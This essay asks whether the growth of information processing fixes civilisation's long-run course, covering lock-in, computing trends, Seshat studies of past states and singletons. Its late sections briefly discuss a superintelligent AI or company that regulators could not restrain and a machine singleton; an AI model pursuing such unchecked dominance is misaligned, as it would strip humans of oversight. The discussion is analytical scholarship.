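# Does the growth of information processing determine the future of civilisation?

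## What it means for the future to be determined or open

People who write about the far future of civilisation disagree about how much of it anyone can still change. On one view, history is fundamentally the growth of information processing, from cells to brains to states and computers. More capable processors displace or absorb less capable ones, until only a few kinds of major player (actors with enough power to affect civilisation as a whole) can survive, and this process determines most of what matters about the coming centuries. On the opposing view, the growth may well be unstoppable, but it leaves the important matters unsettled, above all whose values prevail and what happens to human beings. A war, a treaty or the habits of whichever group takes the lead could still decide them.

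In this debate, an information processor is anything that takes in information, transforms it and acts on the result. Examples range from a bacterium that senses sugar and swims towards it to a tax office. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or better than humans can. A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, whether engineers designed it from scratch or copied it from a brain. A civilisation is post-human once its most powerful members are no longer unmodified biological humans, whether or not ordinary humans still live in it. A civilisation reaches technological maturity when it has developed nearly every useful technology that is physically possible.

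A feature of the future is historically determined if it comes out much the same whatever present actors do, and open (or contingent) if it could turn out differently depending on events or choices still to come. Physical determinism is the separate thesis that the complete state of the universe at one moment, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. It implies very little about whether history is determined in the first sense. When two chess programs with no randomness play each other, the result is physically fixed, but changing one early move could change who wins. Conversely, the pressure in a room would even out even if gas molecules moved at random.

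Predictability is also distinct from determination, so a successful long-range forecast is not, by itself, evidence that the event was bound to happen. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, points out that predictability comes in degrees and need not fall with distance in time. Nobody may be able to tell where a traveller will be one hour into her journey, even though she will predictably have arrived after five. But she arrives because she keeps choosing to go there, and a phone call with bad news would make her turn back. Her arrival is easy both to forecast and to influence, whereas no one can predict or change the year in which a volcano will erupt.

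### A test for determination

P(F | do(a)) is the probability that the future would have some feature F if someone were to take action a now. The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference. The ordinary conditional probability, P(F | a), also reflects whatever tends to accompany a. For example, if most states that sign arms treaties have no wish to fight, peace will often follow signing even if the treaties achieve nothing. P(peace | do(sign)) is the probability of peace if a state signed regardless of its wishes.

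F is then determined to the degree that P(F | do(a)) is nearly the same for every available action a. A simple measure is the gap between the most and the least favourable action:

Δ(F) = max P(F | do(a)) − min P(F | do(a)), taken over all available a.

If the two extremes are 0.98 and 0.96, the gap is 0.02 and F is close to determined. If they are 0.7 and 0.2, F is open.

The result depends on whose actions count as available. A single firm might be unable to prevent a dangerous technology because a rival would build it instead, while all the firms and governments together could prevent it easily. The technology's arrival is then determined as far as each of them is concerned but open for the group. The test also misses outcomes that depend on chance. If F depends on a future coin toss that nobody controls, P(F | do(a)) is 0.5 whatever anyone does, so the gap is zero even though the outcome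 could go either way. To cover such cases, the variable a must include events, such as an epidemic or a leader's early death, as well as actions. The test then measures contingency in general rather than only whether people can steer the outcome.

Whether F is determined can depend on how finely it is described. Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica apparently each invented writing independently, with scripts that look nothing alike. "Writing exists" therefore looks like a determined feature of large settled societies, but "this script is used" does not. The probability of a coarse feature is the sum of the probabilities of the finer features it covers, so it can stay the same while theirs change. Suppose only three scripts are possible. One early choice gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.09, and another gives them 0.09, 0.3 and 0.6. Writing has a probability of 0.99 either way, so its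 gap is zero, while the gap for the first script is 0.51.

Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture is a more consequential example. He suggests that civilisation will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease. If he is right, technological maturity is determined, given continued effort. When and in what order the inventions arrive, and how people use them, may remain open, and Bostrom notes that having a capability does not imply using it. He also allows that the conjecture could fail, for instance because some possible technology is too hard to develop however long the effort lasts. Two people who agree on all of this could still describe the future differently, one calling it determined because they focus on capabilities and the other calling it open because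 they focus on uses. They would need a further argument to show which of these contains the things worth caring about.

### Replaying history

The test is hard to apply to real history because history happens only once. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to some point in the past, erasing everything since and letting it run again. He thought that evolution would go radically differently in any replay, and that a slight change early on would be enough to cause this. This is a claim of very strong path-dependence, which means that a later state depends on which of several possible earlier events took place. Nobody can replay evolution to check, but researchers can run several copies of a small enough cultural process at once.

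Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did so with pop songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On their website, the Music Lab, 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site popular with American teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. After rating a song from one to five stars, a listener could download it. The researchers measured a song's success by its share of downloads and checked this measure against the ratings, which agreed well with it.

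Salganik and colleagues randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of bands and songs. They split the rest equally among eight "worlds", where participants could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world. The team ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, the eight worlds listed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made the crowd's choices much more noticeable.

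The independent group's choices served as a measure of quality, meaning what this population liked without social influence. To measure unpredictability, the researchers calculated the difference in each song's market share between two worlds, then averaged it over all 28 pairs of worlds and over all the songs. Some difference would arise by luck even without influence, so they also split the independent group in half at random 1,000 times and computed the same figure for the halves. The worlds differed from one another significantly more than the halves did in both experiments, and by more in the second experiment than in the first.

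Which songs did well varied from world to world. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but that almost any other result was possible. The distribution of success varied much less. In both experiments, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, with bigger hits and worse failures. Once people could see each other's choices, it was close to determined that some songs would be far more popular than the rest, but how well a middling song would do was open.

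Van de Rijt (2019) argues in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* that such luck usually fades in settings like this one. A crowd stays stuck on an inferior option only if the next person picks it with a probability at least as high as its share of past choices. Suppose 15% of people would prefer A to B on their own, but 95% of the earliest choosers happened to take A. If newcomers go halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55% of them pick A. Once they are as numerous as the early choosers, A's share is down to 75%. Each later group picks A less often still, until B takes over.

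To see whether this was happening in the Music Lab, Van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared the song rankings in each with the independent group's. In the first experiment, the correlation rose in all eight worlds, from an average of 0.63 to 0.78, close to the 0.79 expected if quality alone had driven downloads. In the second, it rose in seven of the eight worlds, and the average went from 0.57 to 0.66, against a benchmark of 0.75. He regards the correction as nearly complete in both experiments, which seems generous for the second, where the signal from the crowd was stronger. In the one world where the correlation did not rise, a song that was not very popular elsewhere drew more downloads than the song that came top in the other seven, and it kept its lead in both halves.

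Salganik and colleagues had observed that their measure of unpredictability stayed fairly stable as more people took part, and inferred that a longer run would have changed little. But cumulative totals include the early downloads, so they change slowly when newcomers start choosing differently. Van de Rijt also ran a new experiment in which longer sequences of people chose between pairs of pictures, song fragments and texts. The option that people preferred when choosing independently won in every trial.

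The eight worlds in the 2006 study differed only by chance, so the study bears on events and hardly at all on deliberate choices. *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) tested an intervention, the do(a) of the test. It describes a market with 12,207 participants in which the popularity ranking was inverted partway through in some worlds, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, though the very best songs recovered. Van de Rijt later reanalysed the 20 pairs of songs in which the swap had favoured the weaker one, and found that the weaker song's advantage shrank in every pair before the experiment ended. The false ranking affected the market for weeks, but the effect would probably not have been permanent.

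One reason may be that the crowd affected which songs people tried more than which songs they liked. MIT News describes a later model of the Music Lab results in which the share of people who downloaded a song after sampling it was steady across worlds, and the worlds differed only in which songs people sampled.

Songs are an easy case for self-correction, so it would be a mistake to infer the fate of empires from them. Being unpopular doesn't make a song less pleasant to hear or harder to download. Van de Rijt explicitly excludes cases in which popularity makes an option more useful, puts the alternatives out of reach or leads to punishment for dissenters. Popularity often has at least one of these effects among technical standards, states and religions, so early luck should last longer there, though no experiment with a few hundred people per world can show how much longer.

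### Five claims about the long run

Path-dependence ends in lock-in when something holds an outcome in place permanently or nearly so. Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes for some feature remain likely than before. In the notation above, Δ(F) is large before the event and small after it. Asking only whether "the future" is determined therefore overlooks the possibility that a feature is open today and determined later.

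*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, centres on that possibility. It sets out five claims someone might make about intelligent life over millions or trillions of years. The last column below applies the do-test to each claim.

| Claim | Determined today? | What present actors could change |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction: humanity will almost certainly die out within a million years | Yes | The date and what happens before it |
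| Darwinian expansion: life spreads through the stars and rapidly evolves towards maximal reproductive fitness | Yes | Little beyond timing and detail |
| Moral convergence: reflection reliably leads intelligent life to one "higher" goal, such as the happiness of all creatures | Yes | How soon it gets there |
| Permanent unpredictability: at no point will anyone be able to predict the next thousand years of choices | No, and it never will be | Perhaps nothing lasting |
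| Early contingency, then stability: civilisation can stabilise in many different shapes, and which one depends on early events | No, but it could be relatively soon | Potentially a great deal |

Under the first three claims, the future is already determined, but only in broad outline. Someone who accepts the extinction claim can still care whether humanity has ten thousand years left or nine hundred thousand, and what people do in that time. The convergence claim also applies only if a civilisation survives and continues to reflect.

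Permanent unpredictability may leave people today with no lasting influence on the future, although it sounds like the most open of the five to human choice. If later upheavals erase the effects of everything done now, then P(F | do(a)) is the same for every a that anyone can choose today, as with the coin toss, even though the future is undetermined. Of the five, only early contingency followed by stability implies that what people do in the near future could shape the very long run.

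Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman defend this last claim on the ground that AGI would make it possible to preserve values exactly and to run institutions that pursue them. They claim only that this is feasible, and say explicitly that there could still be a strong tendency towards one of the other outcomes. Perhaps almost nobody would choose to set up an institution whose goals they could never revise, or perhaps most people would want much the same things after thinking for long enough. In either case, many stable futures would be technically possible, but what anyone does now might have little effect on which one occurs.

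## The case that growing information processing sets the course of history

Several writers on technology and evolution think that the growth of information processing determines the broad course of history. The computer scientist Hibbard (2021), in *An Information Process Perspective on Our Times*, grants that empires, wars and plagues come and go, but holds that "in the long run it is evolving information processes that drive history". He and the others reason in similar ways, and their case comes to four premises and a conclusion:

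1. An agent that processes information better can predict the effects of its actions better, which gives it more control over its surroundings.
2. Control brings resources and power over rivals.
3. Agents spend some of these gains on further processing.
4. Engineered processors can pass the limits of brains.
5. So the strongest processors come to dominate, and in time these will be engineered ones.

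For the first premise, Hibbard describes a brain as learning a model of its environment, using the model to predict the result of each possible action, and picking the action that best serves the animal's goals. Gershenson (2021), in *Intelligence as information processing*, gives a more general definition that also covers swarms, societies and machines. An agent is intelligent if it transforms information in a way that increases its "satisfaction", a number from 0 to 1 measuring how far it has met its goals.

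The second premise depends on selection. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, the cyberneticist Heylighen argues that in any contest, from selling soft drinks to winning religious converts, the competitor that achieves more with the same investment will win, and the rest must copy it or disappear. He says this holds other things being equal, which is a large qualification, because a well-informed small state can still lose to a badly informed large one.

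Heylighen also supplies the third premise, arguing that more efficient technologies and institutions leave more time and energy for research and make new ideas easier to test and pass on. Gershenson finds a similar loop in biology, where larger social groups favour individuals who can keep track of more relationships, and such individuals can form more complex groups. For the fourth premise, the roboticist Moravec (1993) writes in *The Age of Robots* that machine calculation had improved about a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the twentieth century, while the human brain had barely changed.

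These writers tell the history of life as a series of stages, each with a faster way of learning than the last. The first was genetic. Random changes in genes competed to reproduce, so a species learned only as some of its members failed to breed, and each lesson took generations. Nervous systems let a single animal learn within its lifetime, but most of what it learned died with it. Language let people teach each other complicated models of the world, plan together and, Hibbard notes, lie. Writing let knowledge build up beyond what anyone could remember. Printing let one person address thousands, and central authorities used it to spread a uniform religion and politics. Computers then began to store and transform information outside any brain.

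Earlier stages continued after later ones began, since genes still build brains and brains still write books. "Dominate" in the conclusion therefore has to mean holding most of the power rather than being the only thing left. It would take further argument to show how many kinds of powerful actor would remain and whether humans would be among them.

The total amount of processing doesn't determine who controls it. In Hibbard's account, printing and broadcasting strengthened central authorities because they let a few people speak to many, and the Internet weakened those authorities because it let everyone speak to everyone. He argues that large AI systems are now strengthening them again, because few organisations can afford one that communicates with a billion people. He thinks central control through such systems will probably be irresistible, but that the exact circumstances of the future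 will depend on the goals of the systems' owners. He urges ordinary people to demand openness about those goals now, which would have little point if the growth of processing had already settled everything important.

### The law of accelerating returns

The third premise implies that processing grows, but not that its growth speeds up. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Kurzweil (2001) argues that it does. Evolution uses the best methods from one stage to create the next, so its products improve exponentially, by a constant factor in each period. As a process like computing becomes cheaper, people put more resources into it, and the growth rate itself rises. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limit, but Kurzweil expects a new one to replace it each time. He regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution, which had become too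 slow to maintain the pace.

A simple equation shows what is at stake. If P is the amount of processing available and k is a constant, then

dP/dt = kP^φ

where φ measures how strongly existing processing helps to produce more. If φ is 1, growth is exponential. If φ is between 0 and 1, P keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. If φ is above 1, the percentage rises and P reaches infinity at a finite date. Heylighen uses a model of this last kind, called hyperbolic growth, and says that extrapolating it would give a "singularity" around 2040, which he interprets as the transition to a "global brain" made up of people and computers. No physical quantity can actually become infinite, so the model must fail before then. Better computers help to design better computers in all three cases, which means that pointing to this feedback doesn't show that progress accelerates. One would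 have to estimate φ.

Part of Kurzweil's evidence is a list of milestones. The first steps of life took billions of years, the major innovations of the Cambrian period tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Early tools and fire took tens of thousands of years, and by AD 1000 a major change took a century or two. He concludes that the rate of progress is doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

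Nobody has a rule for what counts as one milestone in such lists. Writers know recent inventions in more detail than old ones, so they tend to list the World Wide Web separately and treat thousands of years of plant breeding as a single step. A scholar in 1500 could have drawn a similar curve that ended with the printing press. Heylighen's figures for communication have a related problem. He estimates that a courier on horseback delivered 0.03 bits per second and that a modern optical cable carries billions, an increase of about 100 billion times in 200 years. But his courier carries one letter, while the cable carries the traffic of many users at once. With a thousand letters in the courier's bag, the increase would be a thousand times smaller, though still enormous.

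Kurzweil also plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 "famous" calculators and computers. It doubled every three years in 1910–1950, every two years in 1950–1966, and every year by 2001. Machines often become famous for being unusually fast, which could distort the trend if fame was harder to earn in some decades than in others.

Hilbert and López (2011) offer a better test in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, because they tried to measure the whole world's capacity. They tracked 60 analogue and digital technologies and estimated the total for each year from 1986 to 2007. General-purpose computing capacity grew by 58% a year, about nine times as fast as the world economy. Two-way telecommunication capacity grew by 28% a year, storage by 23% and broadcasting by 6%.

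Computing did grow exponentially, and the evidence for this does not depend on a choice of famous machines. The evidence that this growth accelerated is much weaker. The world's computing capacity grew by 58% a year, which means it doubled about every 18 months. If a dollar had bought twice as much computing each year, as Kurzweil's latest doubling time implies, and people had not cut their spending, capacity should have grown by something like 100% a year. The two measures differ, since Hilbert and López counted old machines along with new ones, but the comparison suggests that Kurzweil's doubling time was too short. Gershenson also expects intelligence to keep increasing, but thinks that it will not lead to a singularity.

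### Computing power and its physical limits

Comparing computers with brains requires an estimate of how much a brain computes, and the estimates vary widely. Moravec judged that a computer would need a billion calculations a second to detect edges and motion as well as the retina does, and scaled this up to ten trillion (10¹³) for the whole brain. Hilbert and López put the world's general-purpose computers in 2007 at 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second, and equated this with the maximum number of nerve impulses per second in 64 people, or 10¹⁷ per brain. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, which is unsurprising because Moravec estimated the computation needed to reproduce what the brain does, while Hilbert and López counted events inside it.

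AI chips have since overtaken all of these totals. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* describes a database of chip sales that the research institute Epoch AI published in January 2026. According to the database, the world's AI chips had the computing capacity of more than 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and needed over 10 gigawatts of power. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ simple arithmetic operations per second, so the total is about 1.5 × 10²² operations per second. If operations and impulses were comparable, that would match 150,000 brains at the higher estimate and 1.5 billion at the lower one.

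Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the doubling time of this capacity at seven months in January 2026. By August, Epoch AI reported that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at 2.5-fold a year, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate, doubling about every nine months. This is still much faster than in Hilbert and López's period, though they measured general-purpose computers rather than AI chips.

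Physics sets limits to this growth. Landauer's principle gives the least energy needed to erase one bit of information at temperature T, namely kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Ćirković and Radujkov, in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, use the equivalent formula for the largest number of bits that an amount of energy E can process:

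I = E / (kT ln 2)

At room temperature, one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Today's AI chips perform about 1.5 × 10¹² operations per joule (1.5 × 10²² operations per second divided by 10¹⁰ watts). If each operation erases a thousand bits, which is only a rough guess, the chips erase 1.5 × 10¹⁵ bits per joule. Their efficiency could then improve by a factor of about 230,000, or about 18 doublings, before reaching the limit.

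Epoch AI found that the record computing capacity of a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its *AI data centers* gives ten months for the record power capacity. The difference must come mainly from efficiency, which would therefore double about every 23 months. At that pace, conventional computing at room temperature would complete the 18 doublings and reach the limit in about 35 years. Colder machines would have more room to improve, and so would reversible computers, which avoid erasing information.

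Other limits are much further away. Bremermann's limit, the speed of light squared divided by Planck's constant, allows about 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of matter, more than 10³⁰ times the rate of an H100. Ćirković and Radujkov estimate that a civilisation that converted all the matter of a solar system like ours into energy, and computed at the temperature of deep space, could process at most 7 × 10⁶⁹ bits in total. If AI computing kept doubling every seven months from its present level, it would use up half of that total in about 70 years. The physical limits therefore allow processors far more powerful than the brain, as the fourth premise requires, but they do not allow present growth rates to continue for even a century.

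Energy, materials and institutions might stop the growth much sooner. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, argues that a million times as many agents writing better software would soon run short of hardware and energy, and the task would again be to advance the whole economy. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who pointed out in 2010 that companies such as Intel already used their own faster chips to design the next generation. Intel's growth nonetheless slowed as the company became larger. If a new kind of chip takes two years to design and its factory takes two more to build, designing the chip instantly would only double the pace.

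The data centre figures suggest that energy is already important. Based on the doubling times above, about 70% of the growth in computing at the largest sites came from using more electricity, and 30% from using it more efficiently. The world generates roughly 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average. If total AI power use doubled every ten months, as the record for a single site has, it would grow from 10 gigawatts to that amount in about seven years.

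Kurzweil could reply that a bottleneck gives people a reason to find a way round it. In 2001 he predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2019 and that computing would keep growing by other means. Slower growth would also matter little to someone who cares only about where the process ends. This reply is reasonable about the long run, but it gives up the claim that growth accelerates and the predicted dates. It also assumes that people will always find a way round in time, which past successes cannot guarantee.

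### Evidence from past societies

If better information processing brings power, societies that were better at it should have grown larger. Two studies tested related ideas with Seshat, a database in which researchers record the features of past societies century by century. Seshat organises its data by polity, meaning any independent political unit from a village to an empire.

Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, analysed 285 polities from 30 regions, with 414 data points from the Neolithic up to just before local industrialisation. They took nine measures that other researchers had built from 51 variables, including population, territory, levels of hierarchy, writing, texts and money, and combined them into composite scores using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. The first score captures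 77% of the variation and rises when any of the nine measures rises, so it works as a measure of overall complexity. The second captures only 6% and is higher when a polity's writing, texts and money are more advanced relative to its population and territory.

As overall complexity rose, the second score on average fell, then rose, then fell again. Polities first grew mainly in size. After what Shin and colleagues call the Scale Threshold, they developed mainly in writing, texts and money, and after the Information Threshold, size again grew faster. Upper Egypt was near the first threshold around 3600 BC, and the Elamite city of Susa and its surroundings were near the second around 3000 BC. Japan's Kansai region was just below the second threshold in AD 400 and had passed it by 500. By 600 it had a treasury, a Chinese-style script and a formal law code, and the dominant clan had greatly expanded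 its territory. Shin and colleagues infer that low capacity for handling information holds back the growth of medium-sized polities, and that improving it lets them expand again.

The result supports the view that large states need good information processing, but it also suggests that size came first and created the need. Most of the American societies in the sample stopped growing before they reached the first threshold. Shin and colleagues think this may be because the Americas lacked animals that could carry people or heavy loads. They suggest asking why indigenous North American societies did not grow large enough to need writing, rather than why they did not develop it.

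The Inca are harder to reconcile with the thresholds. They passed the second one while scoring very low on writing and money, and they ran the largest empire in the Americas and kept its records on knotted cords. A state could evidently get very large without what Seshat counts as advanced information processing.

A bend in the pattern is unsurprising because the method makes the two scores uncorrelated overall. If they are related at all, the average of one must change direction somewhere as the other rises. But the method did not require size to come before information. Shin and colleagues identified the thresholds by looking at graphs, and they left out the Maya and the Aztecs because the data did not cover them. They also warn that the most complex polities may look alike only because Seshat's variables reach their maximum values. Their suggestion that some societies collapsed because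 their information processing lagged behind their size remains a hypothesis, since the database was too small to test it.

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, compared 17 possible causes of growth across 373 societies from 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. For each society, they measured size, levels of hierarchy and how specialised its government was. They then tried to predict each measure from its value and the possible causes a century earlier, searching more than 100,000 combinations for the best fit.

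The best models for all three outcomes combined measures of agriculture and warfare: the productivity of farming, how long a region had farmed, the sophistication of military technology, and above all the arrival of iron weapons and cavalry. The 17 candidates included an information score based on 13 yes-or-no questions about records, writing and kinds of texts. This score appeared in the best model for two of the three outcomes, but its effect was not statistically significant in either. Even the best model that combined agriculture with causes such as public works, trade, money and information, instead of warfare, fitted much worse.

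The equation for size is

Scale(next century) = −0.24 + 1.2 Scale − 0.04 Scale² + 0.10 Agri + 0.00002 AgriLag + 0.16 IronCav + error

Agri is farm output in tonnes per hectare, AgriLag is the number of years since farming began, and IronCav rises from 0 to 2 once both iron weapons and cavalry have arrived. Scale is logarithmic, so one unit means a tenfold increase. The arrival of iron and cavalry adds 0.32 to Scale, which doubles a polity's size within a century, and the effect builds up over later centuries. In each major region of Eurasia, empires of around three million square kilometres appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did.

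The origin of mounted warfare fits poorly with the second premise. Stateless people on the steppes north of the Black Sea invented it, and it spread from there to the literate empires. So one of the most important changes in the distribution of power before modern times came from people who would have scored close to zero for writing and texts.

A defender of the argument has several replies. Books and scripts are only a part of information processing, and a sword or a bridle also embodies a great deal of knowledge about metal or horses. Turchin and colleagues looked for an average effect across all societies, and could have missed one that matters mainly between Shin's two thresholds. They also tested whether a variable helps to predict later growth, a method they distinguish from the analysis of causal diagrams. This method doesn't directly estimate what would have happened if someone had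 given an illiterate kingdom a script.

*Rise of the war machines*, an earlier study from the same project, offers a more interesting reply. It found that world population and closeness to the main routes of communication predicted a polity's military technology, but the sophistication of its government did not. Larger and better-connected populations have more people to invent things and more neighbours to copy from. Perhaps the information processor that mattered was the network of societies across Eurasia rather than any one state. If so, information processing could have driven military progress without giving a lasting advantage to the polity that was best at it.

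Agreement between such studies would be weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use the same data. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of research that applies mathematical models to history, lists eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which use the Seshat database. Any systematic error in how historians coded the past would affect all six. The two studies here do support the modest conclusion that information processing probably helped large states to function, but there is little evidence that it caused them to grow large.

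### Can the thesis be wrong?

Moving from the state to the network saves the thesis but illustrates a common objection to it. If a cell, a bridle-maker and a continent all process information, one can always find some way in which the winner of a contest processed it better. We can credit the horsemen's success to their skill with animals, but if the literate empires had defeated them, we could have credited the empires' archives equally well. Gershenson's definition has the same weakness, since he says that an outside observer decides an agent's goals, and therefore how intelligent it is.

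The obvious remedy is to choose a measure before looking at the outcome. Raw quantities of information or computation are unsuitable. Hilbert and López point out that the DNA in one human adult can store more information than all the world's technological devices in 2007 combined. By their figures, the nerve impulses of 64 people matched the processing of every general-purpose computer on Earth, but no group of 64 people could have run the world's banks and telephone networks. Hibbard's idea of a model that predicts the effects of actions is more promising. Researchers could in principle compare how well rival states forecast harvests, prices or enemy movements and then see which ones prospered. Nobody seems to have done this for a large sample of past societies. Seshat's score for writing and texts is a cruder substitute, and the thesis did poorly when tested with it.

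The thesis therefore makes predictions only when it is stated precisely enough to be wrong. The case for the coming centuries also relies less on the past than its proponents suggest. Unlike clay tablets, computers already help to design their successors, so the third premise could matter much more from now on than it did in the Bronze Age. If so, five thousand years of history are only weak evidence for it.

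### When more computation brings little power

Growth in processing might not translate into power, even when the measure is well chosen. Moravec, for example, expected robots to retrace the evolution of animals, with reptile-class machines in 2000–2010, mammal-class ones that learn on the job in 2010–2020, and human-class reasoning in 2030–2040. He estimated the computing speed each step would require, from one billion instructions per second for the reptile to three trillion for the human. Computers reached these speeds by the dates he forecast, and a single AI chip is now hundreds of times faster than the human-class requirement. But adaptable robots had not found "jobs everywhere" by 2020. Moravec had expected robotics research to produce the software by adding animal-like abilities a few at a time, and this took longer than the hardware did.

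Some things are also hard to predict no matter how much computing we do. Ćirković and Radujkov note that complicated systems can amplify small uncertainties exponentially, so any forecast eventually breaks down. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, making the initial measurements a thousand times better delays the breakdown by only ten doublings, or twenty days. A further thousandfold improvement adds only another twenty days. Politics and markets may well behave similarly. If so, the first premise is true, but with sharply diminishing returns.

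Control does not always require long forecasts, though. A thermostat keeps a room warm without predicting tomorrow's weather, because it continually measures and corrects the temperature. An agent that observes and reacts quickly can control much more complicated systems in the same way, and speed is the clearest advantage engineered processors have over brains.

Institutions can limit power too. According to *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, many societies shrank because they did not develop the rules and offices needed to govern larger areas or cope with changed conditions. Increases in complexity have nevertheless been more common than decreases. Better information processing might help people design such rules, but they would still have to agree to them.

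In a direct contest, small advantages can be decisive even when returns diminish. Vinding uses chess to argue that the human range of ability is wide and that the best players are not far below the ceiling. Computers needed more than four decades and a millionfold increase in computing power to go from beating novices to beating the world champion in 1997. They gained about 2,000 Elo rating points over 20 doublings of computing power, or 100 points per doubling, though better software accounts for part of the gain. The highest human rating ever is 2,882, and estimates put perfect play at about 3,600. A player 700 points behind can expect to win only about 1.5% of the game points, even though the gap looks modest on an absolute scale. A 100-point advantage, roughly one doubling, is enough to win 64% of them.

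A lead in information processing stops mattering only when both sides are close to perfect. In noughts and crosses, a child who has learned the game can hold any computer to a draw. War, trade and research are far more complicated than chess, so people and machines are probably far from perfect at them, and a lead in processing could matter for a long time. Unlike chess players, though, states don't start with equal resources. A state with better plans but half as much steel as its rival may still lose, so how big a lead in processing has to be to prove decisive depends on how evenly other resources are spread.

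## The case that only a few kinds of major player will remain

A player that leads in information processing could win many contests without eliminating those that come second or third. Anyone who thinks that only a few kinds of major player will survive therefore needs to explain what would eliminate the rest or make the survivors alike. The number of kinds can differ from the number of players, since a thousand rival companies that all ran copies of one AI would be of a single kind. A world with only three players could still have three kinds if those players were an empire, a church and a machine.

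### Pressures that could narrow the field

The simplest reason to expect fewer kinds of major player is cost. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 will contain two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need nine gigawatts of power. Companies' share of the computing capacity in the study's dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the shares of governments and universities shrank. Rising costs have thus largely removed universities from the frontier.

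Returns to scale favour companies that are already large. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and each customer costs $100 a year to serve. A company with a billion customers needs $110 from each to break even in the first year, while a company with 100 million needs $200. Tyler adds in *The Second Superintelligence* that rivals would find it hard to copy software kept on its owner's servers, and he expects the first AI far beyond human ability to spread everywhere before it meets much competition. He says competition law has stopped companies from merging into one. He doubts that regulators could restrain a superintelligent company, but until one exists, the number of firms depends partly on what governments choose to enforce.

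Copying digital minds mainly threatens variety. Each human surgeon needs a decade or more of training, but the owner of one trained digital mind could run as many copies as the hardware allowed. The best mind for a task could then do it everywhere, for many different employers at once.

Copying could also change how large an organisation can get. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm stops growing when arranging one more task inside it costs more than buying the result from outside. Much of the internal cost comes from monitoring staff and giving them reasons to cooperate, which would be far cheaper if the staff were copies with known and matching aims. But AI could also make it cheaper to draft and enforce contracts between separate firms, which would favour smaller ones, so the effect on firm size depends on which cost falls further.

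A leader might also grow faster than its rivals simply because it is larger. This happens only if growth is faster than exponential, because two economies that both grow exponentially at 3% a year keep the same relative size.

### Who might be left

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses "singleton" to mean a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it controls major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. So could a moral code that required its followers to favour one another, if people who had not adopted it would gain by doing so and it was detailed enough to coordinate everyone. A singleton has only one player at the highest level, but it may contain great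 variety, because its inhabitants could pursue their own goals within its rules, much as citizens of a liberal democracy do.

Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually. He points to the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. Reliable lie detection and better surveillance would help a central power, though he grants that cryptography could hinder it. A group with a decisive lead in AI might stop others from catching up, and a catastrophe could create support for world government, as the two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. However, the trend is less regular than it looks. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. The definition of a singleton is also so broad that outcomes with almost nothing in common would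 fulfil the prediction, which makes it easier to believe but less informative.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a player that would arise through copying. A whole brain emulation is software that mimics a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could save one member's state when it is most rested and alert, run a copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. He thinks this might raise output severalfold. The group could also try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies and keep only the most productive copies. Emulations who cared mainly about their own survival would resist both practices.

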